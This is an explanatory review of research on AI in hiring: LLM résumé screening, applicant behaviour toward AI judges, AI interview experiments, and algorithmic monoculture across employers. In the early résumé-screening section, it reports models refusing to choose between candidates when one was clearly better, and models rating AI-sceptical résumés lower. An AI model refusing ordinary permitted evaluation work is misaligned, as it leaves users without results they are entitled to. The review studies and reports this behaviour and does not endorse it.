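Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, asked whether models can pick the better-qualified of two candidates when the answer is clear. They collected 186 job descriptions and had LLMs write pairs of résumés in which one candidate had everything the other had, plus one to three more qualifications from the job description. Nine models then chose a candidate or declined to choose. The ranges below cover résumés written by two LLMs.

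| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

Most models rarely chose the worse candidate. For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose. A refusal does less harm than a wrong choice if a recruiter looks at both résumés, but a fully automatic system needs another way to choose between them.

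Accuracy was slightly lower when the missing qualification was a soft skill such as passion or curiosity (81%) than when it was an educational credential (85%). The models were only detecting words about curiosity, which are weak evidence that a candidate is curious. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. Gemini and Claude generally did no better on résumés they had written themselves.

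"Better-qualified" in this experiment means matching more of the job description. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model weighs one strength against another. The researchers created 10,800 fictional freelancer profiles for Malt, a European freelance marketplace, paired each with 16 project descriptions, and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to score all 172,800 pairs out of ten. They varied each characteristic independently so they could isolate its effect on the score.

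Candidates with too little experience scored 2.25 points lower than an ideal candidate. The score was 1.2 points lower for those with no reputation on the platform, 0.7 lower for those with quite different technical skills, and 0.5 lower for those who wanted to work remotely on an on-site project. Asking for less than the client's daily rate also lowered the score, apparently because the model treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience or low confidence.

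The model penalised most departures from the project description and gave little credit for exceeding it. Nine years' experience added only 0.07 points when the client asked for at least five. A simple weighted sum of the characteristics reproduced 90% of the variation in scores, so the model worked much like a human-written scoring sheet. The self-taught programmer with one year's experience and no ratings would lose nearly 3.5 points before the model scores anything unusual about them. However, the client did ask for five years, and the experiment couldn't show whether the low-scoring freelancers would have done worse work.

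The opinions expressed in a résumé can also affect how LLMs rate it. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested models on different versions of the same résumé. Most models rated the version that was sceptical about AI below those that were trusting, neutral or silent on the subject. The sceptical version was professional in tone and emphasised checking results and keeping people accountable, which many employers would want from someone who uses AI at work.

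### Names, and a comparison with recruiters

The models preferred certain styles and careers, but they generally didn't prefer certain names. Roy and colleagues added Indian names to the résumés, some with surnames associated with protected castes, and ran a similar test with American surnames. They found little or no bias overall. Individual scores could still differ widely. After the researchers removed two qualifications from an IT résumé, one model gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Such differences went in both directions, which suggests instability more than prejudice.

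Hoffmann and colleagues also found almost no average effect from names that sounded female or Arabic. But when Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, most models tended to pick White men least often, while GPT-5 chose nearly evenly among the groups.

Human recruiters are less systematic. For *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador. Each recruiter chose between two candidates for each of ten vacancies. The candidates in a pair had similar education, experience and age, but could differ in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants. Teams of simulated recruiters running on GPT-4o-mini faced the same choices.

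The researchers measured how closely each recruiter's choices followed those of a typical AI. The humans were 1.77 standard deviations less machine-like than the basic AI team, but only 0.3 more machine-like than a team that chose at random. A mixture of 89% random choice and 11% basic AI fitted the human results best.

The candidates were deliberately similar, so this doesn't mean that recruiters choose at random when one candidate is clearly better. A coin toss is arguably fair when little separates two people, as Abril and colleagues point out. An LLM, by contrast, tends to repeat its preference. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, only about 2.5% of pairs got a different score when the researchers asked again. A model can be this consistent when the wording stays the same and still react strongly when it changes.

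### When everyone's application is polished

An applicant's choice of words can be a source of error, but it can also be useful information if good applicants write better or take more trouble over each application. Economists call a well-written or careful application a costly signal. It is informative because weaker or less interested applicants find it harder to produce, but an LLM makes it easy for everyone.

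Suppose readers score cover letters out of ten. Strong applicants average 7 and weak ones 5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If a reader takes one letter from each group, the strong applicant's scores higher about 92% of the time. Then everyone starts using an LLM, which raises the averages to 8.5 and 8.3 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.5. The strong applicant's letter now scores higher only 61% of the time.

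Résumés become less informative when the LLM helps weak writers so much that the gap between the groups shrinks proportionally more than the random variation. Greater similarity alone doesn't have this effect. If the LLM had halved both the gap and the standard deviation, the strong applicant would still win 92% of the time.

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied the platform Freelancer.com. According to Pagan and colleagues, they estimate that employers hire high-ability workers 19% less often when AI removes the information from written applications. But Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (2025) that software that helped people write their résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring, according to Xu and colleagues.

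Both results can be true, because a better résumé can help one person get a job while most others write as before, even if employers would learn less from résumés once everybody used the same tool. The kind of help probably matters too. Correcting a good electrician's spelling removes a distraction and may make the résumé more informative, whereas writing a thoughtful letter for someone who hasn't thought about the job makes the application less informative. In a separate study, Wiles and Horton gave generative AI to both employers and job seekers. Pagan and colleagues report that this increased the number of applications without making matching more efficient.

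Letters written by LLMs can still convey facts about the candidates. All eleven models in Pagan and colleagues' experiment wrote in almost uniformly positive language, so readers could learn nothing from a letter's enthusiasm. The evaluators still agreed closely on which candidates were stronger when they saw only the letters, presumably because the letters drew on different CVs. But an employer who has the CV and the advertisement can't learn much more from a letter that an LLM wrote from them.

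This is a particular problem for people with unusual histories. The database administrator who spent six years as a carer would naturally use a letter to explain what she learned. If employers stop trusting letters, they may rely more on job titles, degrees and past ratings, where she looks weaker. Automated screening may not reward her explanation either. When Pagan and colleagues' evaluators could see the CV, they rewarded letters most for similarity to the advertisement and to the CV, and her experience as a carer may appear in neither.

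## How candidates behave when a machine judges them

Some young jobseekers in Britain say that automated interviews make them act like machines. In an asynchronous video interview, the applicant reads a question on a screen, records an answer on a webcam and gets no reply. A person or an AI assesses the recording later. *Automated job interviews and the implications for young jobseekers* (University of Sussex, 2021) quotes some jobseekers who described "becoming robotic" in these interviews. One said you just keep going, "kind of like you are a robot, which you kind of are". Another called smiling at a webcam for 30 or 40 minutes "very much a show".

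These jobseekers knew little about how anyone would assess the recordings, so they behaved in ways they assumed the platform would reward. The more automated the interview, the more they described feeling dehumanised.

Qualitative interviews like these are good at revealing that a reaction exists and how people explain it, but they can't show how common it is, and the Sussex brief doesn't give the number of participants. The study also had no comparison group, so the same people might have forced a smile for a panel of managers. Nor can it separate the effect of being judged by a machine from the effect of the format, since talking to a webcam for half an hour without a reply is strange whoever watches the recording.

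### Experiments on the AI assessment effect

Goergen and colleagues isolated the effect of the assessor in 12 studies with 13,342 participants, comparing people who expected an AI assessor with people who expected a human one.

For their pilot, the researchers posted two job ads for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork, identical except that one said an AI would assess applications and the other said a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Among the 278 applicants, those facing the AI averaged 4.41 and those facing the human averaged 4.02, a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. If you picked one applicant from each group at random, the one facing the AI would have the more analytical score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the judge made no difference. The pilot is weak evidence by itself because the researchers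 couldn't guarantee random assignment on Upwork and the result only just reached statistical significance.

Study 1 did randomly assign its 513 participants. They imagined applying to a fictional college where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a deliberately unspecified task. On seven-point scales, participants facing the AI agreed more with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" (6.00 against 5.59) and less with statements such as "I would go by what felt good to me" (4.20 against 4.82). Both gaps are a little over 0.4 standard deviations, so the figure comparable to the 57% above is about 62%. Even participants facing a person described themselves as more analytical than intuitive, so the AI strengthened an existing tendency.

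The effect was smaller in a representative American sample, at 0.30 standard deviations. Knowing more about AI or liking it more made no significant difference. The effect was stronger among younger people, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that one could easily reach significance by chance.

### The baseline and the 27% figure

People also polish their answers for human judges. In Study 3, the researchers first asked some participants to describe their approach to tasks without mentioning any assessment. This group averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. About two fifths of the shift away from the baseline therefore occurred with a human judge as well. (The baseline is only a rough guide to what people are really like, since it is still a self-description in a survey.)

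At least four days later, participants described themselves again, some of them to the other kind of judge. Those who faced both averaged 6.00 when the AI was judging and 5.52 when the human was. Goergen and colleagues found that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job with the AI judge but not with the human.

That figure is easy to misread. The study involved no real hiring, and the researchers chose the threshold themselves, though other thresholds gave similar patterns. Many people score near the threshold of 6, so a small shift in scores moves many of them across it. People's answers also vary from day to day whoever the judge is, so some people would pass only with the human. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, assuming scores follow bell curves, puts that group at about one in ten.

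An employer that ranks applicants would see less change than one that uses a fixed threshold, because a ranking changes only if some people adjust more than others. Participants here did differ, and the same published figures imply that perhaps a third of them described themselves as less analytical to the AI than to the human.

Being analytical isn't robot-like in itself, but some results from Study 3 are closer to what critics fear. Participants rated their creativity, risk-taking, effort, and attention to ethical and social considerations lower when the judge was an AI. These results are exploratory, so another study should test them directly before anyone relies on them.

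### What people believe about AI

The later studies replaced rating scales with a ranking task, in which participants ordered eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers truthfully told them that the ranking would determine who could join an exclusive pool of research participants.

A ranking's score is the sum of the places given to the four analytical attributes. A lower score means that someone describes themselves as more analytical. Someone who ranks all four at the top scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, someone who ranks them all at the bottom scores 26, and an even mixture scores 18.

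| Study | Median with an AI judge | Median with a human judge | Median in a third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 18 | None |
| 5a | 18 | 20 | 20, after considering that their expectations of the algorithm could be wrong |
| 5b | 19 | 20 | 21, after giving a reason why an algorithm might focus on intuition |
| 6 | 18 | 20 | 19, when an AI judged the early stages and a human made the final decision |

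The effects in the table are small. A two-point difference could come from moving one analytical attribute up two places in a list of eight. Expressed as correlations, the gaps between AI and human judges range from 0.06 to 0.15; researchers conventionally call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

Studies 5a and 5b help explain why people adjust. Participants in Study 1 strongly believed that an AI would put analytical qualities first. They rated this priority at 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human, a gap about three times as large as the change in how they described themselves. This doesn't prove that the belief causes the behaviour, so the researchers changed the belief. The AI assessment effect disappeared when people were asked to question the belief, and it reversed when they were told it was a misjudgement to think an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition. In that case, participants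 presented themselves as more intuitive to the AI than to a human.

The instruction in Study 5b was a strong hint about what to emphasise, so the reversal isn't surprising. But it supports the researchers' explanation that applicants offer whatever they think the judge wants. The preferences of actual hiring tools played no part in the reversal.

Many employers say they use AI early and let a person decide. Study 6 came closest to this arrangement, and the effect was roughly half as large as with an AI alone. It might be weaker still when employers don't mention AI. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played a company's hiring games without being told who or what was assessing them. Most suspected an algorithm was assessing them. Applicants with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

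Most of the 13,342 participants described themselves in online surveys, using ratings or rankings. The main results don't come from recordings of how people spoke, so they can't confirm the Sussex jobseekers' account of stiff smiles and flat delivery.

### Applicants who exaggerate

The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes research on hundreds of online jobseekers who recorded answers to questions such as "Why should we hire you?" Those who knew that an AI would evaluate their videos reported considerably more exaggeration and "deceptive embellishments" than those expecting a human. The researchers found the same pattern when they analyzed the videos.

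Akshat Lakhiwal, one of the researchers, says applicants were "throwing the kitchen sink at the situation". That behaviour is hardly flat or passive, but it fits the explanation from Goergen and colleagues, because in both cases people who don't know what the machine scores highly act on a guess. Some guess that it is logic, and others try everything.

The commercial AI tool in the study scored applicants who exaggerated as highly as those who earnestly described having the same qualifications. Human evaluators generally penalised the exaggerators and gave their highest ratings to people who seemed authentic. An employer using such a tool may therefore have more reason to worry about hiring people who oversell themselves than about hiring robot-like candidates.

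Explaining the assessment helped candidates behave authentically. The researchers told one group that the AI would look for facial expressions, verbal sentiment and keywords, and would rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. This group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human to assess them. Many employers keep their criteria secret for fear that applicants will exploit them, and Lakhiwal accepts that other research supports this fear. Disclosure could have both effects, since an applicant who knows about the keywords might work more of them into an answer without lying.

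The university's summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the extra exaggeration would change many hiring decisions.

### A field experiment with 70,000 applicants

Unlike these studies, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) followed applicants into a job, and its results are much more favourable to AI. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI agent that holds a spoken conversation. Applicants who talked to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive.

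The paper's earlier version, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), describes the setting in more detail. A recruiting firm was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Applicants learned at the start that they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding, and applicants knew that a human would decide. Applicants in a third group could choose their interviewer.

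*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, reports a comparison of the 53,660 applications that went directly to either an AI or a human interviewer. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a difference of about ten offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month.

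Recruiters gave the AI's interviewees higher interview scores, mainly by moving people from low to medium. They might have been more generous to people they hadn't interviewed themselves, but generosity alone should have produced worse hires, and the hires seem to have been slightly better. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. However, a month is too short to show much about who becomes a good colleague.

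In AI interviews, applicants talked more like machines in some respects but not in others, and human recruiters rewarded them for the machine-like speech. The transcripts show more conversational exchange than in human interviews, but fewer questions from applicants and fewer small acknowledgements such as "mm-hm". *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that applicants used fewer filler words and spoke more directly. Applicants also rated the interaction as significantly less natural than a human interview.

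That doesn't seem to have filled the jobs with cold people. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that the hires performed well with customers, and he concludes that the AI gave no advantage to applicants with weak people skills. The productivity result is consistent with this. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruiting firm after the study, but the researchers had registered their plans in advance and say the firm had no role in the analysis.

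Given a choice, 78% of applicants chose an AI interviewer over a human one, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. Applicants interviewed by the AI were about as satisfied as those interviewed by humans, and fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3% against 6.0%). However, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they were unwilling to talk to a machine, and 7% of AI interviews had technical problems.

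The experiment changed who asked the questions, but humans judged the answers in both groups, so it doesn't test what happens when a machine judges them. It also provides little evidence about jobs that depend on originality. A call centre agent needs to speak clearly and follow a procedure, which is roughly what a structured interview with an AI requires. Jabarian himself thinks the current technology best suits high-volume, structured roles.

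### A second experiment, with software developers

The AI had a larger role in *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 36,862 applicants for a junior developer job to one of two routes. On one route, recruiters chose finalists using résumés and a résumé score. On the other, the AI interviewed applicants by video for up to 45 minutes and rated their skills, and recruiters chose finalists using its reports. Each route produced 35 finalists. Human interviewers then judged all 70 without knowing which route each had taken.

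Of the finalists who came through the AI interview, 54% (19 people) passed, compared with 34% (12 people) of the others. The gap is large, but the numbers are small, and the margin of error runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of résumés to 43 in favour of the AI. A later version of the paper leaves out people who applied more than once, which reduces the count to 34,493 applicants. In that version, the researchers calculate that chance would produce a gap of this size about 15% of the time.

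Differences in effort could also explain part of the gap. Only a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it, and in practice the recruiters ignored the rest. Those who completed it may have been keener. Even those who failed the interview were more likely than those who dropped out to report a new job five months later (21% against 16%).

The later version adds another experiment that addresses this problem. All 1,108 applicants had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters could read the reports. Among finalists chosen from résumés alone, 28.6% passed the last interview. The pass rate was 17.5 percentage points higher among those chosen with the reports. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Recruiters seem to have learned something useful from the reports that they couldn't get from the résumés.

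Applicants with weaker résumés also benefited. Finalists chosen with the reports had lower résumé scores on average. In the larger experiment, the third of applicants whose rank rose most under the AI's ratings averaged 2.7 years' experience, compared with 5.6 for the third whose rank fell most. The self-taught programmer from the earlier example, who has the skills but not the degree, might benefit.

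Aka and colleagues compared an AI interview with a résumé, not with a human interview, and almost any competent interview might beat a résumé. The job was technical, so playing up their analytical side probably did applicants little harm. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the interviewing software and advertised the job. For each hour the AI interview saved recruiters, applicants spent about 53 hours.

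### Why a conversation may differ from a recording

The Sussex jobseekers disliked talking to a camera, while most of the Philippine applicants were content to talk to a machine, possibly because it answered them.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much the interview format matters. In its experiment, the format put off far more applicants than the use of an AI judge did. The study randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different next steps. Among those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so. The share who stayed in the process was 68% for a live Zoom interview with a person and 40% for a recorded interview. Within the recorded group, telling applicants that an AI would assess them, instead of a person, reduced completion by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance.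 Asking for video instead of audio reduced it by 6 points.

This result doesn't contradict Goergen and colleagues, because people deciding whether to take part may care about different things from people choosing what to say. The researchers also asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine receiving an invitation. These participants rated a recorded interview as less fair than a live one (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10) and assumed that the employer had invited more of their competitors.

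The recruiters' software in this study, a widely used commercial tool, scored only transcripts, not faces or voices. Smiling at the webcam would not have raised an applicant's score from the tool, though a human assessor watching the video might have noticed it. The tool's scores predicted who would find a new job within a year better than the human assessors' scores did, so the recorded answers still contained useful information. But the tool's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a job.

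A responsive interviewer could change applicants' behaviour in at least two ways. First, follow-up questions leave applicants with less to guess about what the employer wants. If the interviewer asks "What did you do when the customer complained?", the applicant learns that the employer cares about handling complaints. The Georgia researchers got a similar improvement by explaining the criteria in advance. Second, a follow-up gives another chance to someone whose first answer was too short. The self-taught programmer, who is terse with software, would leave a short recording, but an interviewer could ask for an example.

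Second, follow-up questions make exaggeration harder to sustain. Aka and colleagues found that 21% of the applicants who completed the AI interview had listed a required technology on their résumés but couldn't demonstrate any knowledge of it when the AI asked. An independent developer checked 180 of the AI's skill ratings, agreed with 96% of them, and thought the rest were too lenient. The tool in the Georgia study only received finished recordings, so it couldn't question a doubtful claim.

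Responsiveness probably isn't the whole explanation. Avery and colleagues' Zoom interviewer read out the same five questions as the recorded interview and was told not to depart from them, yet a much larger share of applicants took part than in the recorded interview. The presence of a person, or an appointment with one, may matter even without follow-up questions. The Zoom group had only 94 people, so its exact completion rate is uncertain, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

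The studies also differ in country, occupation and what applicants stood to gain. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* mentions two-way communication as only one possible explanation researchers have examined for people's reactions to highly automated interviews. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to randomly assign applicants for the same job to a recorded interview or a responsive AI, tell half of each group that a human will judge them and half that an AI will, and compare what they say.

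## Whether shared tools reject the same people everywhere

An applicant underrated by one employer's tool can apply to another employer, but that may not help if both use the same tool. Researchers call many employers' reliance on the same tool algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. *Picking on the Same Person* extends the term to tools that are only similar, for instance because their developers trained them on the same data.

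Human recruiters at separate firms can turn down the same people without sharing a tool, because they share a prejudice or need the same skills. Shared or similar tools also don't guarantee uniform outcomes. In the experiments in *Picking on the Same Person*, models that shared training data reliably failed the same individuals more often than chance would predict. But adapting models from one general-purpose model did not always make their outcomes more uniform, and the method of adaptation made a large difference.

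Critics worry most about systemic rejection, in which a person is rejected by every employer they apply to. That concern is separate from whether the people who get hired resemble one another.

### How a better tool can leave every firm worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that replacing a recruiter with a more accurate tool may no longer help a firm hire better people once its competitor buys the same tool. In their main model, two firms each rank the candidates using either their own recruiter or the vendor's tool. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

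In a simplified version, two applicants are excellent and several are mediocre. A recruiter overlooks each excellent candidate half the time, while the tool overlooks each 35% of the time. The two recruiters' mistakes are unrelated. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring an excellent candidate.

| The firm uses | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 65.6% | 64.0% |
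| The tool | 79.2% | 65.0% |

Each firm is better off with the tool whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 65.0% chance, down from 65.6% when both used recruiters. When the firms share the tool, both overlook a given excellent candidate 35% of the time. Two separate recruiters both overlook that candidate only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), because the second recruiter judges the candidate independently.

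The loss is small here, as it was in the paper's own examples. In one case with three candidates, sharing the tool reduced the total quality of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss also depends on the tool being only moderately better than the recruiters. If it overlooked excellent candidates 30% of the time, two firms sharing it would each have a 70% chance of finding one, and both would gain.

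Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate tool does this kind of harm. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking but not in all, and in one well-known model, sharing a tool makes no difference. The theorem shows that a better tool can make hiring worse, but not that this is common.

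### Rejections at 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues have the best data on how often real tools agree. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, built all the screening models. Each applicant had an ID, so the researchers could follow the same person across employers. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications and a recruiter was unlikely to look at applicants the model didn't recommend.

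Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Some people would receive none even if the models' decisions were unrelated, so the researchers calculated how many to expect by chance.

Suppose someone applies to three positions that recommend 40%, 50% and 80% of their applicants. If the decisions are unrelated, the chance that all three reject this person is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%. For *k* positions, where position *j* recommends a share *s*ⱼ of its applicants, the formula is

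$$P(\text{no recommendation})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-s_j).$$

The researchers calculated this for each applicant's set of positions and averaged the results. This average is how often every position in a set would reject its applicant if each considered a different, randomly chosen person. If 15 of 100 applicants to the three positions above were recommended for none of them, systemic rejection would be 2.5 times as common as chance predicts.

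The observed rate was above the chance rate for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if ten unrelated decisions each rejected half the applicants, about 0.1% of people would receive no recommendation, compared with the 4% observed. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The roughly half a million people who applied to two to four positions provide stronger evidence.

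Identical models explain little of this agreement. Different companies shared 42 of the models, but very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies. More often, different models used the same data about a person, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. Separate models may therefore be less independent than they seem. Someone who played badly in a noisy room, for example, would be judged on those results by every pymetrics employer they applied to in that period.

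Agreement beyond chance doesn't show that the models were wrong. If some applicants are less suited to most of these jobs, competent recruiters with no shared tool would also tend to agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability, so they couldn't check this.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with those of Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. In that study, systemic rejection was about as common as expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the higher-than-chance rate in their own data may be a feature of assessment by a single vendor. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and gender, so employers had few differences in ability to agree about.

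Systemic rejection can be common without exceeding the rate expected by chance. In the same comparison, about 29% of the fictional applicants with four applications heard back from none of the firms, nearly three times the figure at pymetrics, because they contacted only about a quarter of applicants. A callback is also harder to get than a recommendation from a screening tool.

### Whether applying more widely helps

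Bommasani and colleagues next asked whether people could avoid systemic rejection by applying to more jobs. They ran 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of the models, or 11%.

This is only mildly reassuring, because applicants don't know which models would recommend them. If the least successful person chose 25 of the 495 models at random, they would have about a 6% chance of receiving no recommendation. Many of the 52 models that would recommend this person may also have screened for jobs in other countries or in fields that didn't interest them.

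A second, more realistic simulation limited each person to models that had assessed other people with overlapping applications, about 145 models on average. Applicants had to make 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated. They would need still more to be reasonably sure of an interview, because a recommendation only puts them in the group that a recruiter might consider.

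The researchers also looked for adverse impact, which in American practice means that a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. They found no adverse impact on any racial group when they combined all the positions. When they analyzed each position separately, 10.6% had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants', respectively. The analysis covers only people who reported their race, and adverse impact doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination. But it occurred even though pymetrics tries to remove such differences from each model.

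### The dispute over systemic exclusion

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single employer's arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, because a rejected applicant can go to an employer with different criteria. One hiring manager might interview only people with purple shoelaces, and another might hire only people who enjoy puns. But a tool that replaces a thousand managers applies the same arbitrary criteria everywhere, so it could shut the same person out of much of the labour market for no good reason. This could happen even if the tool passed the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups. Creel and Hellman therefore want to keep tools from rejecting the same people everywhere, for example by adding some randomness, instead of trying to make every decision less arbitrary.

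Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point that people must pass through to reach opportunities. They describe a society where people can gain wealth and respect only through a contest for warriors at age sixteen. Even if every child had the same training, a gifted scribe would have no route to either. Any flaw in the contest would also do more damage, because nobody could take a different test. This resembles the worry about unusual candidates, who need more than one way to show what they can do.

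*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the well-known case of Kyle Behm, taken from a book by Cathy O'Neil. Behm applied for job after job without success, and eventually learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of his mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless doubt that shared tools exclude more people overall. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whatever tools the firms use. A candidate rejected by one firm will also not necessarily be rejected by the next, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up ranks first for the other firms.

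The smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

- With a shared tool, there are six possible rankings. C goes without a job in the two that put C last, so the chance is 2/6.
- With separate tools, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C goes without if Firm 1 puts A first and Firm 2 puts B above C, which happens in six pairs. C also goes without if Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C, which accounts for another six. The chance is 12/36.

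Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way. Separate tools can even exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Firm 1 hires A, Firm 2 hires C, and B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Firm 1 hires C, Firm 2 hires A, and B is left out again.

This is a good reply to the claim that shared tools must increase unemployment, but it is less convincing about screening, where the number of people who pass isn't fixed. A pymetrics model recommends everyone who scores above its threshold, so the number of people with no recommendation can rise or fall without any change in the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing screening is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They also reject the idea that people an algorithm screens out never had a chance,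 comparing them to a team that misses the playoffs but began the season with a chance of winning the championship.

That seems right for most applicants. But some have strengths that only a human reader would notice, and getting them past the screening tool could change who is hired. Hedden and Raghavan deliberately study a setting in which algorithms make the entire decision, so their argument doesn't cover this case.

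They also consider whether a shared tool would leave the same people jobless year after year. They think this is unlikely with a decent tool, because it would respond to recent performance and new qualifications, which change over time. But rejection also changes a person's record. Someone without a job has no recent performance, and after six months they will fail the filters for employment gaps that many employers use. A shared tool could therefore turn one unlucky year into several, although separate employers with the same rule about gaps would have the same effect.

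### What firms lose by sharing a judgement

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by two objections about information. One is that a shared tool gives up the benefit of many separate judgements. The other is that it may explore too little, so employers never discover how good some kinds of candidate are.

Peng and Garg (2023) give the strongest version of the argument about separate judgements in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. In their model, many firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off, and applicants accept the offer they like best. If firms evaluate separately, an applicant gets a job when their best score is high enough. With enough firms, almost everyone gets a lucky score somewhere, so the differences between applicants' best scores mostly reflect ability.

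For example, suppose one applicant is better than another by one standard deviation of the error in a single evaluation. If each is evaluated once, the better applicant scores higher about 76% of the time. If 25 firms evaluate both separately, the better applicant's best score is higher about 92% of the time. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the market hires almost exactly the most valuable applicants, even if every firm judges applicants poorly.

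The result holds only if very large errors are rare and the errors are independent. If very large errors are common, the best score mostly reflects who benefited from one. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg in which hiring then approaches a lottery. Real recruiters also share some mistakes, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents, so separate evaluations have a smaller advantage in practice.

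A shared tool does have benefits for applicants in this model. Anyone who passes the cut-off at one firm passes it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. With separate evaluations, people more often have to settle for whichever firm happened to rate them highly. Extra applications also help much less under a shared tool, which favours people who can't make many.

Peng and Garg assume that all firms value the same qualities. They expect a shared tool to do more harm where firms value different ones, because it would give less weight to strengths that matter only to particular firms. For example, a former nurse who has learned to program may be an average candidate at most software companies but an exceptional one at a company that makes hospital software, and a single score for programmers would not reflect the difference.

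Firms that share a mistake may all fail to hire the people who would reveal it, which extends the missing-outcomes problem from one firm to the whole market. Firms can't all employ the same top candidate, so they have to work down the list, which limits the problem somewhat. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms that began with separate information still made better choices overall than firms that began with the same information. The simulation assumes that every firm learns how all the other firms' employees perform, but real firms don't.

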